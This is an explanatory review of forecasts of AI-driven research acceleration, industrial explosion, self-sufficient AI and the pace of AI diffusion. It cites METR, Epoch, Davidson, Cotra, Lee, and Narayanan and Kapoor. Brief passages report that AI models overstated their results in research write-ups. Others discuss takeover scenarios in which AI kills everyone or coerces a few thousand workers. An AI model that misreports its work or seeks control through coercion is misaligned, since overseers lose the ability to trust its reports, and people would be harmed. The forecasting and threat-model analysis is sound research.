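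The simplest model can't hold for long. Even if $r$ were 3.6, a company couldn't make ten doublings in two days if each one required a new AI model that takes three months to train. Some improvements can be made after training, though, and these are much faster. $r$ should also fall as software approaches its physical limits.

Even if $r$ is below 1, automating AI research could still produce a large one-off gain. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) expects AI progress to become two or three times faster once AI does all the research, even if progress never accelerates after that.

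### Experiments need computing power

The main objection to a software explosion is that a company can copy its AI researchers but not its chips. The researchers have to train models to test their ideas, so a million of them would spend most of their time waiting for chips to become free.

A limited supply of chips can slow progress considerably even when it doesn't limit research completely. In Cotra's simple model, where research needs four times the labour to go twice as fast, doubling software efficiency would speed up research by a factor of $\sqrt{2}$ instead of 2, and each doubling would take $2^{1/r-1/2}$ times as long as the one before. With an $r$ of 1.2, each would take 26% longer. Progress would accelerate only if $r$ were above 2.

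Davidson and Houlden's figure of 1.2 is the return on cognitive work alone, so the whole of this discount doesn't apply to it. It is harder to know whether an estimate from the past still holds when AI has multiplied the labour a thousandfold and the number of chips has hardly changed, because no company has ever been in that position.

METR's findings at Anthropic provide the first real evidence on whether limited computing power would hold back automated AI research. Research labour there grew very quickly while computing power kept growing at its usual rate, and progress still roughly doubled in speed. Davidson argues that this rules out the strongest version of the bottleneck objection, in which extra labour makes little difference unless computing power also grows faster. A bottleneck could still appear at three or ten times the old pace, which he always found more plausible. Some new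 algorithms may also show their benefits only in larger training runs, which need more chips. Davidson now thinks an intelligence explosion is more likely than he did before the report, but "far from inevitable".

Better research taste is a partial answer to the objection because it gets more out of each experiment, but nobody has measured how large that gain can be.

### Other routes, and what could slow them

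Genewein and colleagues treat self-improvement as one of four routes from AGI to superintelligence. The others are scaling up existing methods, inventing new ones, and combining many AGIs into a group. All four could happen at once, and progress on one would help the rest.

Scaling is the easiest route to forecast because it has a track record. Each year, computing power per dollar grows about 1.5-fold, spending on hardware about 2.5-fold, and the efficiency of algorithms about threefold. Together, these increase effective compute about elevenfold a year, which Genewein and colleagues round down to ten. Ten more years of tenfold growth would multiply effective compute by 10 billion. Even if each AI stayed at human level, a company could then run billions of copies at many times human speed, and it is hard to see how that would fall short of superintelligence. It is much less certain that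 the growth can last that long.

New methods are almost impossible to forecast. Groups of AGIs could form something like a fully automated corporation, and they would be able to communicate faster than people. An AGI chief executive could talk to every employee, so the company would need fewer layers of managers. But human organisations do well partly because their members know different things, and it is unclear whether many copies of one model would gain as much from working together.

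Genewein and colleagues also take self-improvement to include more than AI designing its successor. An AI can produce data that makes the next model better. For example, the game-playing program AlphaZero became superhuman at chess and Go by learning from games it played against itself. A group of AIs could also divide up its work, do it with fewer resources, and use what it saves to grow larger and specialise further.

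They list seven things that might slow progress:

- High-quality training data could run out.
- Money, energy and chips might not grow fast enough.
- Today's neural networks may not be able to reach AGI at all.
- Research may become harder as the field matures.
- Systems that learn mostly from human ideas may be poor at forming new ones.
- People may be unable to evaluate AI that is better than they are.
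- Governments or companies could choose to slow down.

Each of these frictions has a possible remedy. For example, AI can generate practice data, and more efficient software needs fewer chips. Genewein and colleagues don't claim to know whether the remedies will outweigh the frictions. Some frictions affect only certain routes. A chip shortage would hurt scaling most, and would matter less if progress came from better algorithms.

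The evaluation problem is the hardest to avoid, because every kind of self-improvement needs a way to tell whether a change helped. This is easy for a chess program, which wins or loses, and fairly easy for code that has to run faster, but much harder for a research plan that might produce useful results in a year. AI can help evaluate changes, but its mistakes can then affect which changes are kept.

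### How much has AI sped up AI research?

The best evidence so far is in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic for eleven weeks, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and studied internal data, including test scores for unreleased models, training compute, headcount and staff surveys.

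METR measured Anthropic's progress with the company's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval: 1.5 to 2.8). METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause this, and guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration.

The estimate of 1.9 is more uncertain than its interval suggests. Other reasonable analyses give values from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gives 1.4. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) lists two more of METR's caveats. The index consists of tasks that are easy to check, which may exaggerate the improvement in real work, and progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make any later period look fast.

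Outsiders can't check the most important evidence, because Anthropic redacted most of it. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed with many of METR's conclusions and accepted that the redactions make its work harder to verify, but argued that the details would show other companies how to go faster. One sceptic quoted in Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) objected that the report "is missing too much". Cotra, who works at METR, also called for far more concrete evidence. It seems safe to conclude that Anthropic's progress has accelerated, but readers of the public version can't tell by how much, or how much of the acceleration is due to AI.

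METR also looked for bottlenecks that would stop further progress in the next twelve months and found no significant ones. It isn't confident about this because its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as more data arrived. Anthropic redacted the bottleneck analysis too.

Anthropic's employees report much larger gains. In informal polls, users of its best internal model estimated that AI made them about 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR considers the polls very weak evidence. Even if the employees are right, research as a whole would not go 12 times faster, because they still share the same chips. In Cotra's model, 12 times the labour speeds up progress by a factor of $\sqrt{12}$, or about 3.5.

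The same reasoning applies to code. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's staff added eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. In July, METR (2026) calculated that researchers were therefore getting more than twice as much done, if the new code is as good and as concise as the old. If coding used to take half of a researcher's time and the other half has not sped up, a standard economic model gives $\sqrt{8}$, or about 2.8, times the output. Also accounting for the limit on chips reduces that to about 1.7 times the progress.

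Controlled experiments avoid the problems with polls and code counts, but they cover much less. In a METR trial in early 2025, software developers took 19% longer on tasks when they used AI. By February 2026, METR (2026) thought developers were probably working faster with AI than a year earlier, though its new data were too weak to show how much.

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) reports a pilot from November in which participants had eight hours to make a training script run faster. METR randomly gave them either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. This is a large gain between models, but it comes from a single task with an easily measured goal, and nobody in the comparison worked without AI.

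Ramez Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* presents the main evidence on the other side. It draws on data about how OpenAI and Google use AI internally, where the work is messier than in benchmarks. The tasks that AI can reliably complete there are much shorter than METR's time horizons suggest. At OpenAI, the length of these tasks also grew far more slowly from June to October than *AI 2027* projected.

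This is a serious problem for forecasts that extrapolate time horizons, but less so for the November forecasts, which rely mainly on how fast Anthropic's models are improving. However, the estimate of that speed also comes from well-specified tasks, and Naam's argument uses little or no data from Anthropic, so the two sides are partly describing different companies.

### How much research can AI do by itself?

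A company can double its pace with AI assistants and still depend completely on its human researchers. METR's interviewees said AI was speeding up research mainly by assisting people, although there were signs that it would soon contribute more on its own. METR also concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training by itself.

In September 2026, Anthropic published an estimate of how much of its research and development Claude leads, based on its own models' ratings of individual pieces of work. By this measure, Claude led 26% of the work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Benjamin Todd, whom Mowshowitz quotes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, extrapolates from this estimate that Claude will be leading research at Anthropic by mid-2027, and that research could be close to fully automated by the end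 of that year.

The trend is hard to extrapolate. If the share had kept growing by the same factor, it would have passed 100% within about three months. Growth therefore has to slow, and the date of full automation depends on the level at which it does. The measure is also imperfect, because the raters are AI systems related to the one they rate, and Claude may fail without supervision at tasks it leads under supervision. The share of work Claude leads may also overstate its contribution to progress, since the few people who choose the research goals may matter far more than their number suggests.

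AI has done much worse on tests of original research. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), Epoch AI asked models to invent a training method as good as a recent human-developed method they had not seen. Each model could spend thousands of dollars on experiments. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's improvement, and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both overstated their results in their write-ups.

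Kirgis and colleagues had found something similar in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026). They gave AI agents two research questions that people had already studied in unpublished work, and asked those researchers to judge the agents' papers. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the researchers rejected both papers.

The sample is small, with only two questions and one training method, but the failures follow the same pattern. The agents could write the code and run the experiments, but they fell short on research taste (finding a good idea) and evaluation (judging honestly whether it had worked). These two skills matter most once AI has taken over the coding. In the AI Futures Project's terms, these results put AI much closer to an Automated Coder than to a Superhuman AI Researcher.

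Nobody can say how many years that gap represents. If AI's research taste improves as quickly as its coding did, the dates in the November forecasts are realistic. If improving it requires feedback that takes months to arrive, companies could have excellent automated engineers for a long time and still need people to decide what those engineers should build.

Anthropic's risk policy treats the risk from automated AI research as urgent. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but said those models might already have crossed its early warning threshold. On 10 November, Anthropic announced that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models.

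Tests of original research also go out of date quickly. Anthropic finished training three stronger internal models between July and October. Epoch AI tried two newer models on its task, and they did better without fully solving it, but they had already been exposed to the human method. A fair test requires a human discovery that the models haven't been exposed to, and any such discovery stops being useful for testing soon after publication.

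## When could AI run the physical economy without people?

However capable AI becomes, it runs on chips that people make and electricity that people supply. If technicians stopped coming to work, the data centres would eventually shut down. AI could run without people only if machines also did the physical work, from mining quartz to replacing burnt-out electrical transformers.

*The Industrial Explosion* (Davidson and Hadshar, 2025) describes how AI might come to run the physical economy without people through an industrial explosion, in which automated factories build more automated factories and so accelerate the growth of physical production. Davidson and Hadshar expect this to start after an intelligence explosion and to be slower at first, because a company can run millions of copies of an AI model as soon as it has trained it, but would need years to build millions of robots.

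| Stage | What does the physical work | What it needs | Rough estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-directed human labour | People who follow AI's instructions | AI that plans and manages better than people do, plus phones or other sensors | Ten times today's output within a few years |
| Fully autonomous robot factories | Robots and other machines | Machines that can do every manual task at least as well as people | Robot numbers double in about a year |
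| Nanotechnology | Machines built on an atomic scale | Technology that nobody has yet developed | Doubling in days or weeks |

Davidson and Hadshar call their work a rough research note, and its numbers are best read as orders of magnitude.

### People directed by AI

In the first stage, AI does the thinking in factories and on building sites while people do the physical work. A worker might wear a phone whose camera and microphone let AI follow the job and give live advice. AI could also use recordings from a whole factory to redesign its production line, or coordinate thousands of people on one project. None of this needs better robots, so it could spread quickly if workers put up with it.

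The tenfold increase comes from multiplying three guesses. Studies of mostly manual jobs suggest that the very best workers produce 1.6 to 1.9 times as much as the average, so Davidson and Hadshar assume that AI could roughly double a typical worker's output. The best firms are about three times as productive as the average firm. The manual workforce might also double as office workers who lose their jobs to AI move into physical work. The product is a twelvefold increase, which they round to ten.

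In the comments on *The industrial explosion*, the online version of the note, one reader passed on David Manheim's objection that the estimate for workers assumes productivity follows a normal distribution, in which nobody is many times better than average. If a few workers are that good, AI that taught everyone their methods would raise output by much more than estimated. However, studies of manual work usually find something close to a normal distribution.

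The assumed doubling of the manual workforce is less plausible. Manual workers already outnumber office workers worldwide, so their number would not double even if every office worker switched. Without that doubling, the estimated increase is only sixfold. The estimate also leaves out the limits of machines. If a steel mill's furnaces already run day and night, a better crew won't get much more steel out of them.

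### Factories that build factories

People can only work so fast, however good their instructions are. In the second stage, robots take over the manual tasks one by one until production needs no human labour. The factories together could reproduce the whole system without any single robot having to copy itself. For example, one factory might make motors and another the machine tools for making motors. Many of the early robots might be humanoid, since today's equipment is designed for human bodies, but more specialised machines would probably replace them.

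Davidson and Hadshar base one estimate of the speed of this process on American manufacturing, which produces about 48 cents of value a year for each dollar of buildings and equipment it uses. If all of that went into new buildings and equipment, the stock would double in about two years. They think management by AI could cut this to a year or less.

Their other estimate is based on how soon a humanoid robot could earn its own price. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that worked day and night, and was twice as productive per hour, would do $240,000 worth of work a year. If it cost $100,000, it would earn that back in five months. But nobody can build new factories in a few weeks, and a robot's price today includes only a small share of the cost of the factory that made it. Together, these raise the doubling time to between one and two years. AI would also replace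 the engineers and managers whose pay is part of the robot's price, which lowers the doubling time to about one year.

Both estimates assume that the robots' entire output goes into making more robots and factories. Davidson acknowledged in the comments that people today reinvest only about 20% of what they produce. At that rate, each doubling would take five times as long.

Factories had 5 million industrial robots in 2025, 9% more than the year before, according to *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*, a September 2026 release from the International Federation of Robotics. At that pace, the stock doubles every $\ln 2/\ln 1.09 \approx 8$ years. Ten doublings would bring it to about 5 billion, more than one robot for every worker in the world. That would take about 80 years at the present pace, or ten years if the stock doubled annually.

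It would take less than ten years if robots became cheaper as factories made more of them. Based on other industries, Davidson and Hadshar guess that the cost of a robot halves after the number of robots doubles between one and five times, and that halving the cost makes growth twice as fast. If it takes $k$ doublings to halve the cost, and the first doubling takes a year, the $n$th doubling takes $2^{-(n-1)/k}$ years.

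| Doublings needed to halve the cost | Length of the tenth doubling | Total time to reach 5 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Cost never falls | 1 year | 10 years |
| 5 | 15 weeks | 5.8 years |
| 3 (the average for the whole economy) | 6.5 weeks | 4.4 years |
| 1 | 17 hours | 2 years |

The last row is absurd, because factories would have to make 2.5 billion robots in 17 hours, and mining, construction or something else would hold them up long before that. The other rows are less extreme, but the doubling can't begin today, because most industrial robots are arms that weld or move parts in one place and couldn't dig ore or build a power station. A one-year doubling time applies only once machines can do all the work of making machines.

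### A closer look at the one-year estimate

*AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) reaches a similar figure using far more detailed data. The US government publishes input-output tables, which record what each of about 400 industries buys from the others, such as the steel used to make trucks and the electricity used to make steel. Companion tables record each industry's buildings and equipment. Binder uses these tables to calculate the fastest rate at which the whole system could reproduce itself if machines did all the work but production methods stayed as they were in 2017.

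The longer version, Binder's *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026), adds complications one at a time. With plants running around the clock apart from maintenance, the results are:

| Added to the calculation | Time for the economy to double |
|---|---|
| Nothing (labour is free) | 10 months |
| The cost of robots and computing | 11 months |
| Costlier mining and energy | 12 months |
| Delays in construction and delivery | 14 months |
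| Consumption by people | 26 months |

Binder's agreement with Davidson and Hadshar is weaker evidence than it seems, because they credit him with helping to suggest one of their two methods. His figures are still the better evidence because they cover the whole supply chain, though they may be too cautious. In a later part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, he estimates doubling times of four to eight months, before allowing for consumption, if factories adapted their methods to cheap robot labour.

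Today's economy couldn't grow at any of these speeds because it makes too few of the things that growth requires. Machinery is about 1% of American output, but would be 17% in Binder's fastest-growing economy. He therefore expects total production to take several years to double after AGI arrives. Electricity generation would take about four years to double and another two to double again.

### How fast could robot production grow?

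In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, Denain and Rivière (2026) of Epoch AI study the years before robots can build robots. They assume that ordinary engineers and factory workers run the expansion and have as much money as they need.

| Type of robot | Made in 2025 | Recent doubling time of yearly production |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months |
| Four-legged robots | 81,000 | 10 months |
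| Robotic arms | 570,000 | 8 years |
| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | 33 million | 3.5 years |
| Drones | 16 million | 2.7 years |

Denain and Rivière don't trust the humanoid trend, because it starts from very few robots and most buyers want them for research or marketing. DCNews' *Peste cinci milioane de roboți industriali lucrează deja în fabricile din întreaga* reports that the robotics federation counted only about 7,000 humanoids sold for industrial and professional use in 2025, many of them to produce AI training data.

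Suppose robots became good enough at the end of 2027 that almost every employer wanted them. A new factory takes six to nine months to build in China if everyone hurries, and usually two years or more in the West. The scarcest parts are precision reducers, the gears that let a small motor move a heavy limb. Today's output of suitable reducers would be enough for about 500,000 humanoids a year if all of it went into them. Denain and Rivière conclude that the world could then clearly be making 1.5–3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030. They find 5–10 million plausible, and more than 15 million unlikely unless things go unusually well.

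Making 5–10 million a year would mean that production had doubled every seven or eight months since 2025, so this analysis is consistent with rapid doubling. But the industry starts so small that, even after this growth, building a billion humanoids at 10 million a year would take a century. Early growth also depends on taking capacity from the rest of the economy, by converting car plants and buying up gears that other industries use. That can't go on for many doublings, so how fast the entire supply chain can copy itself matters more in the end.

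### Materials, chips and regulation

Davidson and Hadshar doubt that raw materials will run short, because people have got around past shortages by using less, finding substitutes or mining better. Binder's figures mostly support this view. Mining is only about 1% of output, so even a large rise in the cost of metals barely slows growth. Oil is the exception, because building an economy four times as large with present methods would use up most of the remaining oil. Switching entirely to solar power with batteries, or to nuclear power, would lengthen the doubling time from about 11 months to about 17 or 18, before allowing for construction delays and consumption.

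Even that may be too fast for solar. Binder's calculation includes only four hours of battery storage, and he agreed with a commenter that this isn't enough. A reader of Davidson and Hadshar's note pointed out that a solar panel takes one to four years to generate the energy needed to make another panel. A factory powered by such panels can't double faster than that, though better panels or nuclear fusion could remove the limit.

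Advanced chips might be a worse bottleneck than metals. In the discussion of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, one commenter doubted that extra spending could quickly expand an industry as complicated as chipmaking. Binder replied that chips are a small part of the total equipment an automated economy needs, but admitted that his tables might not show the problem because they count chips within a larger sector. His answer is only partly convincing, because a shortage of even a cheap part can stop production.

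Governments could also refuse to allow any of this. Davidson and Hadshar say people may choose not to go through all three stages, and their estimates leave out regulation. Binder expects regulation to slow the process but not stop it, because any country that allowed the robots would soon be far richer than its neighbours. This argument assumes that many countries could get the necessary AI and chips. If only a few could make them, an agreement among those few might hold for some time. In Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and MacAskill discuss whether authoritarian states might lose the race to AGI but still win the industrial race.

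### Nanotechnology

In the third stage, very small machines assemble almost any structure that physics allows. Davidson and Hadshar expect smaller machines to reproduce faster, as smaller organisms do. Some bacteria double within hours, but they may be too simple a model for machines that have to rebuild an economy. Fruit flies, which have brains, can multiply from two to about 200 in eight days, and rats take about six weeks to double.

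Their other argument extrapolates from the falling cost of robots. With 5% of the sunlight that reaches the Earth, it would be possible to power 100 trillion robots as efficient as human bodies, a billion times the number of humanoids made so far. If doubling times fall tenfold for every thousandfold increase in the number of robots, a billionfold increase would shorten them a thousandfold, from a year to about nine hours. More cautious assumptions give a few days, and the most aggressive ones give less than a second. Such a wide range is a good reason not to rely on this method.

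The biological comparison isn't much stronger. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) accepts it as proof that physical things can double very fast, but calls it weak evidence about AI. Hardly anyone has studied how much work developing nanotechnology would take, even for a vast number of AI researchers. Davidson originally treated doubling times of days or weeks as an upper limit on speed, but withdrew this because engineers might outdo evolution. They might also fail to match it, since an industrial economy has to make things that fruit flies can't, such as lathes. He also says AI might skip the robot stage and go straight to nanotechnology or small-scale biotechnology.

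### AI that could survive without people

The economy could grow enormously and still depend on people. Binder reasons that if people still had to do one task in 20, those freed from the other 19 could move to it, and production could grow 20-fold before it ran short of workers. But production would stop if those workers disappeared.

In January 2026, Cotra proposed a stricter milestone, self-sufficient AI. It requires a set of AI systems, together with their chips, power plants, robots and factories, that could keep making copies of itself indefinitely if every human suddenly died.

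To stay switched on, the AIs would have to use robots to repair and eventually replace power lines, cooling systems and buildings. They could make their first additional copies by rewriting their software to run on fewer chips, but after that they would need more hardware. Robots would have to mine very pure quartz, turn it into silicon wafers and print circuits on the wafers with lithography machines to make chips. They would also have to build data centres for the chips and power stations to run them.

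Lasting indefinitely is harder still. The AIs would have to find new materials and energy sources as old ones ran out, cope with pollution from their own industry, and prepare for rare disasters such as geomagnetic storms. Cotra thinks this would take new science well beyond what people know today.

To run the physical economy without people, AI would need both the ability to do the work and enough machines already in place when the people were gone. Suppose AI could run every power plant in the world, but electricity companies still employed human repair crews and had bought few robots. If everyone died, the grid might fail before the AI could build the robots to fix it. The same AI would be self-sufficient in a world that had already automated its power plants.

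Cotra considers this an advantage of the definition, since it forces forecasters to say how quickly companies will adopt AI. She expects AI companies and chipmakers to automate as fast as they can. She doubts that regulation, culture or physical bottlenecks would delay adoption in the AI industry by more than a couple of years after AI can do the work. She thinks a self-sufficient AI population might exist within five years and more likely than not will exist within ten.

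The milestone matters to her because of the risk that AI kills everyone. AIs that killed everyone before becoming self-sufficient would destroy themselves too. They might still take control of the world earlier, while they relied on people for some physical work.

### Cotra against Lee

The journalist Timothy B. Lee, who writes *Understanding AI*, expects self-sufficient AI to take about 50 years. In his debate with Cotra in *Asterisk*, he gave it less than a 10% chance of arriving within 20 years and a 10–20% chance of never arriving.

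Much of the disagreement is about robots. Cotra thinks today's humanoid robots are of little use mainly because the AI controlling them is poor, which better AI would fix. Lee thinks their bodies are inadequate too. Human hands are full of touch sensors and can apply just the right force, and a human body can work for decades and heal its own cuts. A robot that needs factory repairs every week isn't worth buying. After someone builds a good prototype, Lee expects it to take another 10 to 20 years to make hundreds of millions of affordable, repairable robots.

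The evidence on hands favours Cotra. Binder points out that amputees have farmed and welded with simple split hooks, and that people have used remote-controlled arms to handle radioactive material since the 1940s. Denain and Rivière add that better software has let robots do precise work with plain grippers. Durability is a better argument for Lee, because motors wear out even when they are controlled well. In 2025, IEEE Spectrum's *Reality Is Ruining the Humanoid Robot Hype* similarly judged that manufacturers could make hundreds of thousands of humanoids in the near term, but that a capable, efficient and safe one didn't yet exist.

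Lee also raised the problem of tacit knowledge, the know-how that workers have never written down. If everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished and left the machines and textbooks behind, he thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories. Cotra replied that companies will already have trained AI on many of these tasks because automating them is profitable, and that future AI may be able to work out the rest by reading and experimenting. Lee's example is most convincing if AI has to take over a factory it has never run, and much less so if AI and robots have been running the factory for years before the people disappear.

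The timing depends on whether chipmakers have a good reason to automate. Lee wasn't sure they do, because removing people from a chip factory would save on salaries but might not make chips any faster, and the routine tasks are probably automated already. Cotra replied that the main gain would come from building more factories, because demand for AI chips exceeds what the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC can supply. Lee agreed that more factories would be profitable, but suspected that the bottleneck is rare expertise, which may be the hardest thing to automate.

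Lee's main example is Starship's sidewalk delivery robots. When he visited the company six years earlier, the robots worked well and seemed about to spread everywhere. They still haven't, and he suspects that maintenance costs and thin profit margins are partly to blame. That is a fair warning about delivery robots, but it applies less to chipmaking, where the incentive to automate is much stronger.

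Cotra and Lee also disagree about how many people AI would need just before it could do without them. Both can imagine AI directing workers through cameras and earpieces, as in Davidson and Hadshar's first stage. Cotra finds it plausible that a few thousand people could be enough if millions of robots did the rest. Lee expects far more, perhaps tens of millions, because the last 1% of the work is scattered around the world and people would have to be on site to do it, for example at a mine in Chile.

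Lee would watch the number, cost and repairability of humanoid robots in particular. Fast growth in the number of cheap, reliable humanoids would be evidence against his view, even if the robots had clumsy hands, because people could redesign machines with bigger knobs. If robotics advanced quickly but companies bought few humanoids, he would conclude that people remained essential. The number of humanoids is rising fast, but carmakers that test them typically use fewer than ten, according to DCNews.

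Cotra would count specialised machines as well. She wants measurements of how quickly robot hands are improving and how many humanoids companies are making, and would move her forecast later if general-purpose robotics stalled over the next few years. Above all, she wants someone to map the whole supply chain behind AI and track how many people it needs. She guesses that it needs tens of millions today. If the number fell to a few thousand, an AI trying to take over might need to recruit or coerce only that many.

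## How soon, and in what order, does society change once AI has an ability?

A company could build an AI that reads X-rays better than any radiologist, and ten years later radiologists might all still have their jobs. Sarma and colleagues give separate dates for three events that can be treated as stages: the ability exists, it comes into widespread use, and it measurably changes society.

The AI that reads X-rays might reach the first stage when it succeeds in a laboratory trial, the second when hospitals in many countries use it on ordinary patients, and the third when waiting times or radiologists' pay begin to change. Even the date of the first stage can be uncertain. A laboratory test can show that AI reads X-rays well, but Sarma and colleagues warn that the broad abilities people worry about most may be hard to verify that way.

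Researchers disagree about how long the delays between stages will be. Some expect decades, because earlier technologies took that long. Others think that AI could speed up its own spread, or that its most important users will adopt it without waiting for everyone else.

### Why electricity took decades

In 1899, nearly two decades after the first central power stations opened, 3% of homes had electric lighting, and electric motors supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories. These figures come from *New technologies take time to reach the productivity stats*, which summarises work by the economic historian Paul David. According to Roots of Progress' *Big tech transitions are slow*, electric motors transformed factories about fifty years after they were invented.

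The electric motors worked well enough, but the factories had been designed for steam engines. A steam-powered factory typically had one large engine that turned every machine through shafts and belts, so the machines had to stand where the shafts could reach. An owner who just replaced the engine with a big electric motor gained little. The large gains came when owners rebuilt their factories around the flow of production, gave workers more autonomy, and changed how they hired and trained people. Nobody knew the best arrangement in advance, so each industry had to experiment.

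Economists call a related pattern the productivity J-curve. Suppose 100 workers make 1,000 units a week, and the owner takes ten of them off the line for two years to redesign the factory around electricity. Output falls to 900 units while the wage bill stays the same, so productivity appears to drop by 10%. After the redesign, the same 100 workers make 1,400 units. Someone who looked at the figures after one year could conclude that electricity had made the factory less productive. Weak early figures are therefore poor evidence against a technology, but they aren't evidence for it either, because a technology that never pays off would also produce them.

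A technology's early effects can be the opposite of its later ones. Roots of Progress describes how American railways at first increased the number of horses, because people needed more of them to carry goods between stations and farms. Engines replaced the horses only later. Similarly, AI might at first raise demand for people who do the steps it can't do, so rising employment in an occupation is weak evidence that the jobs will last.

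### The case that AI is a normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) that AI will spread about as slowly as electricity did. They call AI "normal" because they expect its effects to depend on people and institutions, which adapt over decades. The term doesn't mean unimportant, since they also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies.

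*AI as Normal Technology* distinguishes four steps between a new AI method and a changed society, each with its own speed limit. The examples are from Narayanan's slides of the same title for a World Bank conference.

| Step | Example | What limits its speed |
|---|---|---|
| Invention of new methods | Large language models | Computing power, and researchers' habit of crowding around popular ideas |
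| Development of products | AI code editors | Products must learn from real use, where mistakes can be costly |
| Early adoption | Individuals make simple apps with AI | People need time to learn new habits |
| Adaptation | Extreme personalisation | Organisations, laws and norms have to change |

Self-driving cars show how safety can limit the speed at which a product improves. AlphaZero needed only hours of games against itself to become superhuman at chess. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop, in which better software let them drive in harder conditions and collect better data, but this took more than two decades. Companies had to avoid crashes while the cars learned, whereas AlphaZero could lose any number of games without hurting anyone.

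Companies also miss errors that appear only in real use. Epic, which makes hospital software, had a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It looked accurate in testing but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, so in testing it could rely on a diagnosis the doctor had already made.

Narayanan and Kapoor think popular statistics make adoption look faster than it is, the best known being that ChatGPT reached 100 million users in about two months. In their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, they point out that the usual chart compares ChatGPT with social networks, which are of little use until your friends join, and with services that were invitation-only or charged a subscription. ChatGPT's growth then slowed, and a year later it had apparently reached only 200 million users. They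 also think two months is too short for the hard parts of diffusion, such as changing how people work, to begin. They would rather know how many hours people use AI and what they use it for. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5–3.5% of work hours.

This criticism of the statistics is persuasive, but it doesn't show that diffusion will take decades, because early use would also be slow before a rapid change. That prediction depends mainly on the comparison with electricity, computers and the internet, and on whether AI can remove any of the limits that slowed their spread.

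### Is AGI a milestone?

If the effects of AI depend on these slow steps, the day somebody builds AGI may not matter much. Narayanan and Kapoor argue this in AI Snake Oil's *AGI is not a milestone* (2025), contrasting AGI with the first nuclear weapon, which clearly worked and changed world politics almost at once. They expect AGI's arrival to be open to doubt and to have no such immediate effect. In their view, no particular level of ability has special significance, and a company's announcement that it had reached one would give other businesses and governments no reason to act differently.

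They also think the usual definitions can't identify AGI when it arrives. OpenAI's definition requires AI to outperform people at most economically valuable work, but whether it does depends partly on what people allow it to do. An AI might know enough to replace a medical researcher, for instance, and still be unable to do the job because no country lets AI run large experiments on patients. If so, people could recognise AGI only after it had spread through the economy. The work that counts as economically valuable would also keep changing, because tasks become cheap once machines do them, and people move on to other work.

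The same reasoning applies to a race between countries to build AGI. Narayanan and Kapoor cite the political scientist Jeffrey Ding, who found that past technological revolutions favoured countries that used new technology throughout their economies, even if another country had invented it. They expect AI models to spread quickly between countries, so a lead of a few months would matter less than good worker training, cloud computing and digital records.

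Narayanan and Kapoor's objection works well against definitions based on economic effects. It is weaker against definitions based on ability, such as the ten-faculty profile of Burnell and colleagues, because testers can apply these before anyone deploys the system. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that developers can train AI to beat a test without making it useful. That is a good reason not to infer economic change from a high score, but the ability can still matter, because an AI company could use the system in its own research as soon as it was ready.

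### Users who won't wait

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and co-author of *AI 2027*, makes a version of this reply in the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025). He thinks Narayanan and Kapoor focus on the most cautious users, while the boldest will determine how fast AI is adopted. A hospital has to hold meetings, pay millions of dollars and train its staff to adopt a sepsis tool, but a doctor can get a second opinion by typing the case into a chatbot. Alexander cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions.

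Narayanan and Kapoor answer that most such use is less dramatic than it sounds. Most doctors in an American Medical Association survey used AI, but this included transcribing notes. Only about 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% a year earlier. The gap between 12% and 76% is too large for both surveys to have measured the same kind of use, so neither figure shows how quickly medicine is changing.

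Average use may not matter much if a few users have enormous influence. Alexander singles out AI companies, governments and armed forces. AI companies face little regulation and know how to use their own models, so almost nothing stops them from adopting each one immediately. If this led to superintelligence, he expects that the AI would help remove other obstacles, for example by influencing bureaucracies to cut red tape.

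Cotra raised a similar worry in a conversation with Narayanan for the magazine *Asterisk*, *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?* (2025). She fears that AI's effects on the outside world will come late and then all at once, because companies will use AI almost entirely to develop better AI and chips. They would sell enough products to keep investors interested, but would have little reason to spend years perfecting a personal assistant if the job would be far easier once AI's abilities had improved very rapidly.

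She also suggested that she and Narayanan were asking different questions. AI won't replace the last worker until the most conservative hospital or law firm adopts it, but the timing of the first explosive consequence depends on the least cautious user, who may be breaking the law and so won't wait for regulators or public approval.

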